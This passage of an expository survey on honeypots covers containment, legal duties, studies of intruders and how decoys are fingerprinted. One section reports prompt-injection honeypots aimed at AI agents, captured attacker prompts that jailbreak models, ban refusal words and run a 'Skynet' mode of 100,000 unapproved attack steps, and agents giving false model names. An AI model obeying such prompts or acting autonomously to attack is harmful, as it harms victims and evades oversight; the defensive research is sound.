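The data is hard to interpret because the monitor has only the contents of memory. To find the list of running programs, it needs a description of how that version of the operating system arranges its memory. An update can change this arrangement, and an intruder who controls the system can alter it to mislead the monitor. If the monitor checks memory only occasionally, it misses what happens between checks, but stopping the machine at every event slows it down, which the intruder may notice. He may also notice that he is on a virtual machine, although many ordinary servers are virtual machines too.

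The Honeynet Project recommends recording at several levels because each fills gaps in the others. A list of keystrokes shows that the intruder started a program, but the owner needs the program itself or its network traffic to find out what it did.

### The containment dilemma

Owners can hide their recording fairly well, but it is much harder to hide containment from an intruder who has a second computer elsewhere. The argument goes as follows:

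1. A hacked computer that belongs to an ordinary person will send whatever the intruder tells it to send.
2. The owner of a honeypot must not let it attack strangers.
3. The owner doesn't know which of the addresses under attack belong to strangers and which belong to the intruder.
4. The owner therefore has to interfere with attacks on the intruder's own machines as well, and the intruder can see there that something is missing.

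Spammers already had a test based on this by 2004. To hide where their mail comes from, they send it through open proxies, which are computers that relay traffic for anyone. Some of the open proxies they found were honeypots. Krawetz (2004), in *Anti-honeypot technology*, reported on the first commercial product for avoiding these, Honeypot Hunter, from a seller of bulk-mail software called Send-Safe. KeyFocus (2004), in *Commercial anti-honeypot tool*, described trying it out. The program runs a mail server on the spammer's own computer and asks each proxy to deliver a message to it. KeyFocus distinguished four kinds of decoy:

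| What the decoy does with the message | Honeypot Hunter's verdict |
|---|---|
| Accepts the connection, records what arrives and never replies | Bad |
| Passes it to a fake mail server | Bad |
| Contacts the real mail server, but holds back the message and pretends to have sent it | Honeypot |
| Delivers everything and keeps a record | Good |

The spammer loses nothing by confusing "bad" with "honeypot", since he can't use either. He is only checking whether the proxy delivers mail, which a decoy can't do for spammers in general without sending spam. Better imitation doesn't solve this problem, and the most elaborate of the three safe decoys was the only one the program positively identified as a honeypot.

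Someone on the same mailing list suggested delivering only the test message. Honeypot Hunter tested each proxy by requesting a connection back to the address the request came from, so a decoy could recognise the test. Kletnieks (2004) replied that a spammer could send the request from one address and receive the message at another. KeyFocus answered that the current version did not do this, so the trick would have worked, but only until Send-Safe changed its program.

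In *Honeypot-Aware Advanced Botnet Construction and Maintenance*, Zou and Cunningham (2006) applied the same idea to botnets, which are networks of hacked computers under one attacker's control. A newly infected computer attacks a long list of addresses, a few of which belong to machines the attacker already controls. If the attack reaches those machines intact, the attacker admits the new computer to the botnet. A honeypot fails this check if its gateway drops or alters the attacks. The attacker's machines are placed randomly in the list, so the honeypot's owner can't pass the check by letting out only the first few attacks.

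Suppose the list has n addresses and only one belongs to the attacker. To pass the test with probability p, the owner has to let through pn attacks, and on average p(n − 1) of them will hit strangers. With 100 addresses, the Honeynet Project's initial allowance of 15 connections gives a 15% chance of passing, provided the gateway doesn't recognise and stop the attack. For an even chance, the owner would have to allow 50 attacks, nearly all of them on strangers. The attacker can also make the list longer, which only delays him.

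Zou and Cunningham described what attackers could do, without claiming that botnets were already doing it. In *Honeypot Detection In Advanced Botnet Attacks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2010) later found in experiments that standard honeypot and honeynet programs were vulnerable to the method. These results confirm that the test works, but they don't show how many attackers use it.

The dilemma mainly affects long-term observation and hardly matters for a honeypot that only has to give warning. Zou and Cunningham concede that the test is of little use to an ordinary worm, because the honeypot has a copy of the worm as soon as it is infected. With botnets, however, the interesting part is what the attacker orders the computers to do later.

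### What the replies cost

The owner can let a small amount of real traffic out and hope that it satisfies the attacker. This has some chance of working, partly because some ordinary computers also have firewalls that limit outgoing connections. A test that relies on rapid scanning would mistake these computers for honeypots, so Zou and Cunningham advise the attacker to scan very slowly. But a slow enough scan may also stay within the honeypot's limit on outgoing traffic.

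Limiting the number of connections a honeypot can make is a poor way to limit harm to other people, since one connection might carry a harmless query and another a fraudulent email that costs somebody their savings. Content filters don't help much with floods, in which thousands of computers request the same web page at once. Each request looks normal, so the honeypot's owner can't tell whether it is part of an attack.

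Redirecting the traffic to imitated destinations protects strangers much better, as long as nothing leaks out. It works against intruders who never check whether their traffic arrived, and probably against worms that move on to the next address, but it fails if the attacker looks at his own server. The owner also can't imitate instructions that only the attacker knows, so a bot cut off from its controller may do nothing worth watching. A common compromise is to let the bot talk to its real controller while redirecting all its other traffic. Stolen data can still leave through that connection, and the owner has to recognise which messages are safe.

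The problem is worse when the defender has taken over a botnet's controller. The attacker can test the controller by sending an unimportant order and checking whether the other computers obey. To pass, the defender would have to relay the order to other people's hacked computers. Zou and Cunningham point out that an order that used to be harmless might now delete files on all of them, because the attacker may have changed the software. Rate limiting doesn't make this risk acceptable, so the defender should probably accept being found out.

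### When a safe decoy attacked other people

Scripted honeypots are supposed to avoid most of these problems, but a flaw in Cowrie shows that they can also harm strangers. Cowrie actually fetches the files that attackers request with `wget` or `curl`, and until version 2.9.0 it did not limit the number or rate of these requests. NVD's *CVE-2025-34469 Detail*, an entry dated 31 December 2025 in the US government's database of software flaws, explains that attackers could therefore use honeypots to flood other people's websites. The victims would see the honeypot's address, not the attacker's. The flaw was present in Cowrie's default configuration.

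OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1280* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw, which researchers at Italy's National Research Council had investigated. CIRCL's fuller record, *CVE-2025-34469 (GCVE-0-2025-34469)* (2025), has a tag for known exploitation, but it also includes a January 2026 assessment by the American cybersecurity agency CISA that mentions only a demonstration.

Honeypot logs from a year earlier support the claim of real attacks. La Grew (2024), in *CURLing for Crypto on Honeypots*, noticed a session on one of his Cowrie honeypots in which someone requested the same cryptocurrency site 1,344 times in about three minutes, while most sessions had about 20 commands. He found many more sessions like it, all from a single IP address, and his counts add up to roughly 438,000 requests for 24 web addresses. La Grew suspected an attempted flood and did not mention a flaw in Cowrie.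 But since Cowrie's download commands made real requests, his honeypots were probably taking part in the flood.

His investigation is also a good example of data collection. One honeypot's log showed an odd session sending seven or eight requests a second, a rate most websites would survive. The combined records showed that two honeypots had received orders to attack the same site over the same few hours. A thousand honeypots at that rate would send about 7,500 requests a second.

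Version 2.9.0 fixed the flaw by limiting the rate of outgoing requests. An owner could easily have missed this, because that version's entry in Cowrie's *Release Notes* describes a new LLM feature but not the limit. Version 2.7.0 had already blocked requests to reserved addresses, including those of private networks, which protected the owner's network but not strangers on the internet. Releases after 2.9.0 closed a way around the block in three other commands and added limits against abuse to one of them.

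The fix brings back the containment dilemma in a small way, since an attacker who orders a hundred downloads can count how many reach his server. That risk seems worth taking, because few of Cowrie's visitors are likely to check, and a hacked computer with a slow connection might also lose some requests.

### Duties to strangers

Zou and Cunningham based their argument on the assumption that owners are liable for what their honeypots do. They expected this liability to grow as cybercrime laws developed, and thought that an owner who failed to secure a honeypot would count as negligent. The assumption is plausible, but whether an owner is liable depends on the country and the facts of each case.

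In the United States, the usual starting point would be the law of negligence. Under Section 302B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, an act can be negligent if it creates an unreasonable risk that someone else will deliberately cause harm, even through a crime. Courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime, but a honeypot's owner can hardly claim that the crime was unforeseeable, because the machine was set up to attract it. The better defence is reasonable care, which would include limiting outbound traffic, supervising the honeypot and updating it promptly. Someone whose Cowrie honeypot was used in a flood in 2024 therefore has a stronger case than someone who still runs the old version.

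Complaints and other networks blocking the owner's addresses may be more likely than a lawsuit. OSV's advisory warns of both, and neither requires a victim to prove anything in court.

Honeypots also raise the moral question of whether strangers should bear any of the risk. The intruder would often have attacked them from another machine anyway, but that is a weak excuse in a case like Cowrie's, where every extra honeypot added to the flood. The three administrators who complained about Cheswick's Jail ended up wanting him to keep it open, but nearly a hundred other sites had no say. An owner who sees in the records that an intruder has broken into somebody else's computer has a good reason to warn the victim, even if this ends the experiment.

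### Privacy

American wiretap law can restrict what a honeypot records, though owners sometimes assume that an intruder has no privacy to protect. Section 2511 of Title 18 of the United States Code generally forbids intercepting electronic communications, with several exceptions. One lets providers of a communications service intercept what they must to protect their rights or property, which suits a company's warning system better than a research project. Another covers recording with the consent of one party, and an owner may argue that the honeypot is a party to what the intruder types. That argument is weaker when the intruder uses the machine to relay a conversation between other people. In 2001, Congress added an exception for monitoring computer trespassers, but it applies to people acting under government authority and doesn't help a private owner working alone.

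In the European Union, the logs can count as personal data. The Court of Justice held in *Breyer v Germany* (2016) that even a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator who has legal means of identifying the person behind it. Recital 49 of the General Data Protection Regulation recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process such data, but only as far as strictly necessary and proportionate. An owner who keeps all logs indefinitely in case they prove useful may find this limit hard to meet.

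The most sensitive material often belongs to innocent people. An intruder may upload stolen passwords or credit card numbers, or use the honeypot to read a victim's email. Data collection then copies this material to another place. Owners can reduce the problem by removing such details before they share records, and by recording on the honeypot's side of the gateway. The Honeynet Project requires the second measure because a recorder on the other side would also capture ordinary users' traffic.

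### Entrapment

In American law, a honeypot that a company or university runs on its own initiative normally doesn't give an intruder an entrapment defence, because the owner isn't the government. The Supreme Court described the two elements of entrapment in *Mathews v. United States* (1988): the government induced the crime, and the defendant was not already disposed to commit it. An intruder can't sue the owner for entrapment either, since it is only a defence to a criminal charge.

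Even a honeypot run by the police would usually be lawful. In *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court accepted that officers may provide an opportunity to commit a crime, and a vulnerable computer left for someone to break into provides only that. English law reaches a similar result. Entrapment is not a defence there, but the House of Lords confirmed in *R v Looseley* (2001) that a court can stop a prosecution if the police caused the crime rather than merely offering an ordinary opportunity to commit it.

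The police would have a weaker case if they sought people out and urged them to attack. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents spent 26 months writing to a man under invented names before he ordered illegal pornography from them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution had not shown that he was disposed to commit the crime before the letters started.

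## What honeypots have shown about attackers

Most honeypot research is descriptive. Researchers put a decoy on the internet and report who came and what they did. Fewer studies are experiments, in which researchers set up many decoys that differ in one respect and compare what intruders do on each.

### Watching people on a real machine

Alata, Nicomette and colleagues (2007), in *Lessons learned from the deployment of a high-interaction honeypot*, studied what intruders do after they get in. They put a Linux virtual machine on the internet for 131 days and gave it 17 user accounts with weak passwords. They changed its kernel to record everything typed on it, and their firewall blocked nearly all outgoing connections.

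Of 248,717 login attempts, 344 succeeded. Most attempts came from scripts that tried hundreds or thousands of accounts in quick succession. A script typically found the password of a new account within about three days, and another eight days typically passed before someone logged in from a different address and typed commands. The researchers counted 197 addresses that guessed passwords and 35 that used them, and no address did both. They concluded that some machines collect passwords and others exploit them. None of the 35 had ever appeared on the group's other honeypots, about 40 low-interaction decoys in nearly 30 countries, so those decoys alone would have revealed the password guessing but not the intruders who used the passwords.

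The researchers then looked closely at 38 intrusions from the last three months. In 26 of them, the intruder corrected a typing mistake with the backspace key, and in seven more the characters arrived one at a time, so a person was probably typing in all 33. The other five were too short to tell.

The intruders weren't very skilled. One checked the kernel version and then ran an attack written for a different version. In 24 of the 38 intrusions, the intruder left behind a readable list of his commands. The researchers had added a login message that pointed to a second honeypot on the same network, but only one intruder tried to connect to it. None of the intruders checked whether the machine was running on VMware, a virtual machine program, although hackers and researchers had already published ways to do this.

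In 21 of the intrusions, someone tried to download a program with `wget`, and the firewall blocked it. About 70% of the intruders never got their programs onto the machine, although they could have sent them over the SSH connection they were already using. They left, came back hours or days later, and tried the same command again. Blocked traffic ought to make an intruder suspicious, but someone who suspected a trap would hardly repeat the command. Alata and colleagues therefore think these intruders were following a recipe and didn't understand why it had failed.

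These intruders may not be typical of intruders in general, partly because there may have been only about eight of them. The 38 intrusions involved eight accounts. Each intruder changed the password of the account he had taken over, usually to one that then stayed the same, and the researchers believe there was generally one person behind each account. A weak password also attracts people who rely on weak passwords, and Alata and colleagues suggested repeating the study with a different vulnerability to see whether it attracted different intruders.

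### Changing the decoy

A group of criminologists and engineers at the University of Maryland used honeypots to test whether threats deter intruders. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two randomised experiments, one with 86 computers and one with 502. Some computers showed intruders a warning after they got in, and the rest showed nothing. The researchers observed 1,058 intrusions in the first experiment and 3,768 in the second.

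The warning banner significantly shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave at once or come back less often. Intruders saw the banner only after they had entered, so they couldn't have used it to choose their targets, and the warning itself probably caused the shorter visits. On repeat visits, the effect was weaker on computers with a fast connection, perhaps because those were more valuable to intruders.

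A shorter visit could mean that the intruder gave up or only hurried. Later studies looked at what intruders typed, with mixed results. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*, found that a banner made intruders less likely to type any commands during longer first visits, and called this "modest support" for the theory. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, a further study by Maimon and co-authors, *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, found that a banner had no statistically significant effect on whether intruders moved around the file system or changed file permissions. So warnings seem to have a small effect on how long intruders stay and an uncertain one on what they do. A banner can't deter a script, so if many of the visits were automated, the average understates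 the effect on people.

Barron and Nikiforakis (2017), in *Picky Attackers*, varied the machine itself. They ran 102 Cowrie honeypots over four months and received 12 million connections from 38,000 addresses. They changed where the honeypots were, which files they contained and how hard they were to enter. For the last of these they ran three rounds, with the following results:

| Round | How an attacker gets in | Honeypots | Successful logins | Share of logins used for relaying traffic |
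|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any password works by the third attempt | 42 | 210,848 | 66% |
| 2 | He guesses one fairly common password | 42 | 1,383 | 15% |
| 3 | He finds the password on a hacker forum or a public text-sharing site | 18 | 93 | 17% |

The passwords in the second round came from the thousand or so most popular in a well-known leak, excluding the top 20. Barron and Nikiforakis expected nearly every password-guessing program to include them, but they estimate that only about 6% of attackers kept trying long enough to guess one. For the third round, they posed as criminals with thousands of stolen logins for sale and gave away nine as a sample. They reasoned that a program could hardly make sense of such a post, so whoever used the logins was probably a person.

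The last column shows that what attackers appear to do on a honeypot depends on which of them can get in. On the open honeypots, two thirds of logins were attempts to relay traffic through the machine. A slightly better password cut this to about a seventh because it kept out most of the group doing the relaying, not because intruders changed their habits. The rounds took place one after another, so changes in traffic over time may explain some of the difference, but the 150-fold fall in logins is much too large to explain that way.

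The comparison of files is more reliable because the versions ran at the same time. Some honeypots had Cowrie's standard contents, some had randomly generated home folders, and some had folders arranged by hand by the researchers, including one called IMPORTANT. Bots behaved the same way on all of them. Human intruders typed more commands on machines with realistic files, and they were more likely to visit after a harder break-in. Realistic files therefore seem worth the effort for studying people, but of little use on a honeypot that mainly receives bots.

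### An imitation factory

The security company Trend Micro took realism much further by inventing a small engineering firm that made prototypes for industrial clients, as *Caught in the Act* (2020) describes. The firm had a website, telephone numbers and employees with computer-generated portraits, and its network contained real industrial controllers. The researchers deliberately left some of its remote access open and watched for about seven months in 2019. Intruders used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and to commit consumer fraud involving phone upgrades and airline miles. They also attacked the machines twice with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment.

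What happened to Trend Micro's fake factory happens to any badly secured office. This is useful to know because discussions of factory security tend to concentrate on saboteurs working for governments. But Trend Micro built only one factory and did not set up an equally exposed machine without the invented company for comparison, so nobody can tell how much the elaborate story contributed. It may have reassured the intruders who looked around, or they may never have cared whose computer it was. A saboteur who wanted to stop a particular plant would also have had no reason to break into an unknown firm.

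### Looking for AI attackers

By 2024, laboratory tests had shown that AI agents could carry out some attacks, but there was little evidence that anyone was using them. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, built a honeypot to find out. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes a modified version of Cowrie with prompt injections in its login banner, its files and the output of common commands. The banner, for example, contained an instruction for any LLM reading it to enter a made-up command, `cat8193`, before doing anything else.

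An ordinary bot can't follow a new written instruction, so a visitor who entered the command was either an AI agent or a person who chose to follow the instruction. The researchers separated the two by speed. Their own test agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, too fast for someone who has to read and type. The researchers counted a visitor who obeyed the instruction as a potential agent, and one who also answered quickly as a confirmed agent.

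In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential AI agents. One obeyed with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds, and Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project, concluded that such agents existed but were at a very early stage of adoption.

In December 2025, the public dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* listed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. If these totals include the earlier count, the honeypot found about one potential agent per million attempts at first and 0.7 per million afterwards, so there is no sign that the rate grew.

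These rates don't give the share of attackers who use AI. Most attempts on an SSH honeypot are password guesses, and a single address made 156,368 of them, so one bot can make more attempts than all AI agents combined. The method also misses agents that ignore the instruction, and an agent that takes ten seconds to process each step before sending a command looks like a person. Agents have changed a lot since GPT-4o, so an outdated test could explain the flat count as easily as a lack of attackers could. The honeypot offered only SSH, and in 2026 other researchers caught agents by offering something quite different.

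### Capturing an agent's instructions

Running an LLM costs money, so some attackers look for models that other people have left open to the internet. According to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026), the security companies SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly accessible servers running Ollama, in 130 countries. With so many real ones online, a decoy that imitates an Ollama server doesn't stand out.

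A fake AI service can record an attacker's plans, which other honeypots can't. A honeypot usually poses as the victim, so its owner sees only the commands that reach it. A fake AI service takes the place of the attacker's own model, so the attacker has to send it the goal, the instructions and the list of tools.

Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports three such cases between March and May 2026. Two operators tried to use Zenity's decoys to run automated attack frameworks, Strix and HexStrike AI, and a third connected OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a persona meant to suppress refusals. According to Infobae, the Strix operator sent a 140,000-character message. It directed the model to attack a working French auction site without asking permission and to keep the tool's name out of all records.

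Symantec made a fuller capture in the summer of 2026 and published it on 21 October. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the attackers sent the decoy their complete working prompt, with definitions of around 74 tools for scanning the internet, breaking into common web software, copying databases and controlling a botnet. In a mode they called "Skynet", the model was to run for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, finding targets, infecting them and installing cryptocurrency miners.

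Much of the prompt was a jailbreak, text meant to make a commercial model ignore its safety rules. The operators described reading other people's passwords and keys as ordinary development work. They also told the model to play a fictional companion who was devoted to its operator and saw any refusal as a betrayal, and they banned expressions such as "illegal" and "I can't" from its replies about code. A day later, the decoy received a request from another address to decode a hidden script. The script would have installed a mining program under the file name `.trace`, preferably on servers for security cameras.

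This is unusually direct evidence of what the operators intended, but much weaker evidence of what they achieved, because the honeypot didn't execute the tools (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The operators set the limit of 100,000 steps, and nobody has shown that the agent got near it. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* treats the thefts and infections as accomplished, but notes that Symantec gave no number of attackers or victims. The decoy received over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most came from people or programs looking for open models and trying stolen keys.

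### Identifying the model behind an attack

Symantec could read the agent's instructions because the operators sent them. When an agent attacks an ordinary server, the defender sees only its requests and commands. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify an agent's LLM and harness from these alone. The title refers to the Book of Judges, where the pronunciation of a word revealed where a person came from.

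One decoy offers the access keys of electrical substations through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting LLMs to tools. Before a session opens, a visiting agent has to state which model it runs on. MCP doesn't require this, but the request looks plausible. The decoy then requires a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to reverse the change before it releases the keys. The agent supplies all this to get the keys, so the defender obtains the model name it gave and a sample of its writing.

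In 80% of the test runs, the agent declared a name more than once, and in 32% it gave at least one false name. One agent running on Grok-4.6 made 123 attempts and gave 41 different names, some of them in several spellings. Most of the false names were placeholders, such as "test-model", or names of retired models. The researchers therefore compiled a list of both kinds and took the first properly formed name that wasn't on it. This method found the correct name in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given.

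To identify a model from its writing, they cut the text into sequences of two to five characters and count them, giving more weight to sequences that are rare in other texts. The averages form a long list of numbers, f. They prepare a similar list Tₘ for each known model m from earlier attacks, and an overall average μ. They then choose the model with the largest value of

cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

The cosine is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. Subtracting μ removes what all the models have in common when they write this kind of document and leaves what is particular to each one.

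The researchers tested this with 15 models, so random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The second decoy in the table uses A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate with each other.

| Evidence used | MCP decoy | A2A decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 88% | 90% |
| Writing | 45% | 54% |
| Declared name, or writing if there is no valid name | 91% | 92% |

The combined accuracy stayed between 90% and 92% when the agents used a harness or pursued a kind of task new to the classifier. Accuracy based on writing alone fell to 36% in the worst case. The combined figure of about 90% therefore mostly measures how often an agent fills in a form truthfully, which an attacker can change with one sentence.

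Pasquini and colleagues also tested this by telling agents running on six of the models to give a particular false name, and 92% of the runs did so. The accuracy of the declared name dropped from 95% to 8%, while identifying the model from its writing was still 77% accurate. The researchers suggest trusting a name only if it belongs to a model whose writing is on file, which brought the combined accuracy back to 79%. But all the false names in the test belonged to models not on file, and an attacker who used the name of a model on file would get past this rule.

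The harness leaves different traces. A third decoy, which the researchers tested with four harnesses, leaks three credentials in a log. Hermes Agent shortens certain tokens before the LLM sees them, so a login attempt with a token shortened that way probably comes from Hermes. OpenClaw hides passwords inside web addresses. OpenCode and Claude Code alter nothing, so the decoy also has to use timing. It leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the attacker gives up or moves on, because each harness has its own time limit. It also checks whether requests arrive together or one after another.

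The answer is the harness consistent with every observation. The researchers used the harnesses' source code to write rules for which harnesses fit each observation before the test, and the rules gave the right answer in 92% of runs. The evidence was conclusive in slightly under half of all runs. In the other successful runs, it was only suggestive, because the LLM itself could have produced the same pattern, for instance by setting a time limit. Claude Code ran with only one model, Claude Opus 5, so its result may partly reflect the model.

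All these figures come from attacks that the researchers launched in a laboratory, with models and harnesses they had chosen. On the internet, an attacker may use a model for which there is no record, and the writing test as described would then wrongly pick the closest match. A small live deployment has recorded a few real attempts, including one that the decoy attributed to DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness. Neither that model nor that harness was in the laboratory tests. Asking for a name can therefore point to a model or harness that was not tested, but there is no way to confirm the answer.

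The study also helps explain Palisade's low count. Pasquini and colleagues compared their form with a prompt injection much like Palisade's. Agents revealed their real model in 14 of 15 runs with the form and in none of 30 with the injection. They often sent something in response to the injection, so a honeypot might still have detected them. But they identified it as an injection in every run, and in many they also concluded that the machine was a trap.

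### The visitors who leave no record

An attacker who recognises a decoy and leaves contributes almost nothing to its data. If skilled attackers do this more often than others, the data will make attackers look less skilled than they are.

Suppose 1,000 attackers visit a honeypot and 50 of them (5%) are skilled. Forty of the skilled attackers notice something odd and leave before doing anything revealing, and 95 of the 950 unskilled ones also leave early, for whatever reason. The owner has records of 10 skilled attackers and 855 unskilled ones, and reports that 1.2% of attackers are skilled, about a quarter of the true share.

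If s is the true share of skilled visitors, and a and b are the proportions of skilled and unskilled visitors who stay, the recorded share of skilled visitors is sa / (sa + (1 − s)b). The honeypot's owner knows the recorded share but not a or b. A recorded 1.2% would be correct if both groups were equally likely to stay. If skilled visitors were only a twentieth as likely to stay as unskilled ones, the true share would be about 20%. Collecting more data would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this bias.

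Trends can mislead in the same way. If the number of skilled visitors who left early rose from 40 to 45 out of 50, their recorded share would fall by half. The owner might report that skilled attackers were losing interest, when they had only become better at spotting the honeypot.

The problem affects some studies more than others. Alata and colleagues recorded what intruders typed, so a check for VMware would probably have shown up, and the finding that nobody made one is sound for those 38 intrusions. It doesn't cover people who rejected the machine after a scan. In the Maryland experiments, the computers with and without a banner drew on the same pool of intruders, so the comparison is valid, but only for the kind of intruder who broke into those computers. For attackers who choose a particular victim and never visit unrelated machines, a is zero, so no correction can make the results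 represent them.

An owner can roughly estimate how many skilled visitors leave a decoy early by running a more convincing one next to it. If the better decoy records 3% skilled visitors and the usual one 1.2%, some skilled visitors were probably leaving the usual one early. If both record 1.2%, the two decoys may still share a flaw that makes skilled visitors leave early.

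## What gives a decoy away

A tell is an observable difference between a decoy and the system it imitates, and fingerprinting means identifying a honeypot from its tells. Bridges and colleagues sort tells into four classes: what the machine contains and how it looks on the network, replies that are wrong or badly timed, functions the decoy lacks, and combinations of signs that would prove little on their own.

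Most published techniques for detecting or evading honeypots come from researchers. Durand, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Pouvez-vous détecter le piège?*, collected 33, of which 27 were devised in laboratories and six came from malware. The literature is therefore a better guide to how attackers could recognise a decoy than to how they do.

### Contents and network posture

When a client connects, many services send a banner, a line of text that often names the software and its version. The developer of a scripted honeypot has to write this line, and every copy sends the same one unless its owner changes it. Of the 64 papers that *A Review of Honeypots* (2026) examined, 21 discuss fixed banners, more than any other weakness.

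The fix is usually a small change in a settings file. *Detect Me If You... Oh Wait* (Morishita, Hoizumi and colleagues, 2019) recommends copying a banner that is common on real servers. The study covered 16.2 million servers for FTP, an old file-transfer protocol. The default banner of the honeypot Dionaea appeared on 1,751 of them, presumably nearly all honeypots. A common Microsoft banner appeared on about 800,000, so a decoy that used it would be much harder to pick out.

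The banner also has to fit the rest of the machine. Bridges and colleagues mention decoys that are presented as small household devices but run several databases, or that have too little memory for the computer they imitate. Owners run the extra databases because they want one address to attract as many kinds of attack as possible. They can fix the mismatch by spreading the services over several addresses, but then they need more addresses to observe the same range of attacks.

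A decoy's network location can give it away, and software can't change that location. Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis (2021), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, checked whether a supposed industrial controller was hosted at a cloud provider, since a real one would normally be in a factory. To avoid detection this way, the owner needs an address in a plausible network, which may also change who visits. *A Review of Honeypots* cites a comparison in which decoys on corporate networks received 91% more traffic in a Siemens industrial protocol than those in the cloud, while the cloud decoys received 45% more web traffic.

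An LLM can write varied banners and believable files, but it can't hide which ports are open or change the low-level network traffic that scanners examine, because other software controls both.

### The missing past

A newly installed machine may have the right software and still look wrong because nobody has ever used it. On a real computer, people leave documents, failed logins, old backups and settings they changed once and forgot.

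In *Spotless Sandboxes* (2017), Miramirkhani and colleagues compared people's own Windows computers with malware sandboxes, looking for traces of use such as browser cookies and event log entries. With simple decision rules based on these traces, a program could tell the two apart about 93% of the time. The method also works against a sandbox on ordinary hardware, because it doesn't depend on finding a virtual machine or a hidden recorder.

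The result doesn't transfer directly to servers, because even a busy server may have no browser cookies. An intruder would have to look for other traces, such as earlier logins and files that have changed over time. *A Review of Honeypots* mentions the number of files, the depth of the folders, and whether the files' dates agree with the machine's clock.

Some malware waits for signs of use without trying to identify a honeypot. Durand and colleagues describe Zebrocy, which runs when someone closes a document, and BaneChan, which counts mouse clicks before it attacks. They also describe a way for malware to spread by choosing its next target from the machines that the infected one already communicates with, which means it would never reach an idle decoy.

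The usual remedy is to simulate users who open documents, click and exchange traffic with other machines. An LLM can write the documents, but each added file creates more chances for a contradiction because it has to be consistent with the rest of the system. If a report names an employee as its author, for example, she needs an account, and the login records should show her at work when she wrote it.

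A honeypot's history also has to keep growing, which conflicts with the practice of restoring the machine from a clean copy after each break-in. Restoring it erases the history it has gained since the owner made the copy, unless he keeps the copy up to date. Potemkin creates its machines by copying one reference machine, so an intruder who broke into two of them would find the same files with the same dates on both, unless the owner had varied them.

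### Protocols in unusual cases

A decoy can answer every ordinary request correctly and still differ from the real system when a visitor sends something odd. In *Bitter Harvest*, Vetterl and Clayton (2018) traced this to the way developers build honeypots, which is to take a library (ready-made code for the protocol), write an imitation shell to go with it, and then correct the names and error messages. Cowrie uses a library called TwistedConch, but it imitates machines running OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software.

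A honeypot such as Cowrie and a real server such as OpenSSH can both follow the published SSH standard and still behave differently, because the standard leaves some details open. For example, the sender of an SSH message must add a few meaningless bytes to bring it to a suitable length. OpenSSH once used random bytes, but its developers later switched to zeros in an early, unencrypted message, where randomness gave no protection. Honeypot developers missed the change, so a single message was enough to distinguish Cowrie from OpenSSH. Cowrie's developers have since corrected this.

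Vetterl and Clayton searched for such differences automatically. For SSH they generated about 11.3 million combinations of opening messages, some valid and some deliberately faulty, and sent them to 14 versions of OpenSSH, TwistedConch and two honeypots. They turned each reply into a list of numbers and measured the similarity between replies by the cosine, as Pasquini and colleagues later did with agents' writing. If rⱼ(P) is the reply of program j to message P, the most useful message is the one that minimises

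Σ cos(rⱼ(P), rₖ(P)), summed over all pairs of programs j and k.

The programs differ most on this message. The SSH honeypots' average similarity to OpenSSH ranged from 0.66 to 0.81, partly because the replies contain random material, and no honeypot matched OpenSSH on every message. The researchers repeated the search with honeypots for web servers and for Telnet, an older protocol for remote login, and again found none that matched the system it imitated.

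Correcting the differences from the real software one at a time doesn't help much when there are thousands, since an attacker needs only one that the developer has missed. The lasting fix is to handle the protocol with the real software's code. Vetterl and Clayton modified OpenSSH to work in front of the honeypot Cowrie and did not consider this especially difficult. But the owner then has to keep up with updates to both OpenSSH and Cowrie, and the shell behind OpenSSH is still an imitation.

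Protocol behavior can also give away LLM honeypots, because a conventional program usually handles the connection. HoneyGPT uses Cowrie for this step, so it would share Cowrie's protocol tells however good the model's replies are. The model also introduces errors, and Bridges and colleagues report four kinds that Guan and colleagues identified: gaps in its knowledge of commands, wrongly formatted replies, unbelievable inventions, and contradictions of earlier replies.

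### Response times and extra layers

A honeypot often does more work than the system it imitates. It may record each command, forward it to another machine, or wait for an LLM to respond, and each step takes time.

A slow reply could be due to distance, but an attacker can account for this by comparing two replies from the same address. Suppose a simple decoy answers some requests itself and forwards others to a real machine. If the network takes t milliseconds, producing an answer takes a, and forwarding takes h, the two replies arrive after t + a and t + a + h. The difference is h, however far away the attacker is. Real network delays fluctuate, so the attacker may need to measure many times. *A Review of Honeypots* found that timing was the least common of the probing methods it compared, and attributed this to such noise.

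Honeyd's response delays could give it away regardless of their length. Durand and colleagues report that researchers found in 2006 that the delays came in multiples of 10 milliseconds. Delays on a real network vary much more finely. The pattern probably arose because Honeyd, which delayed packets to simulate distance, released them on the ticks of a coarse clock.

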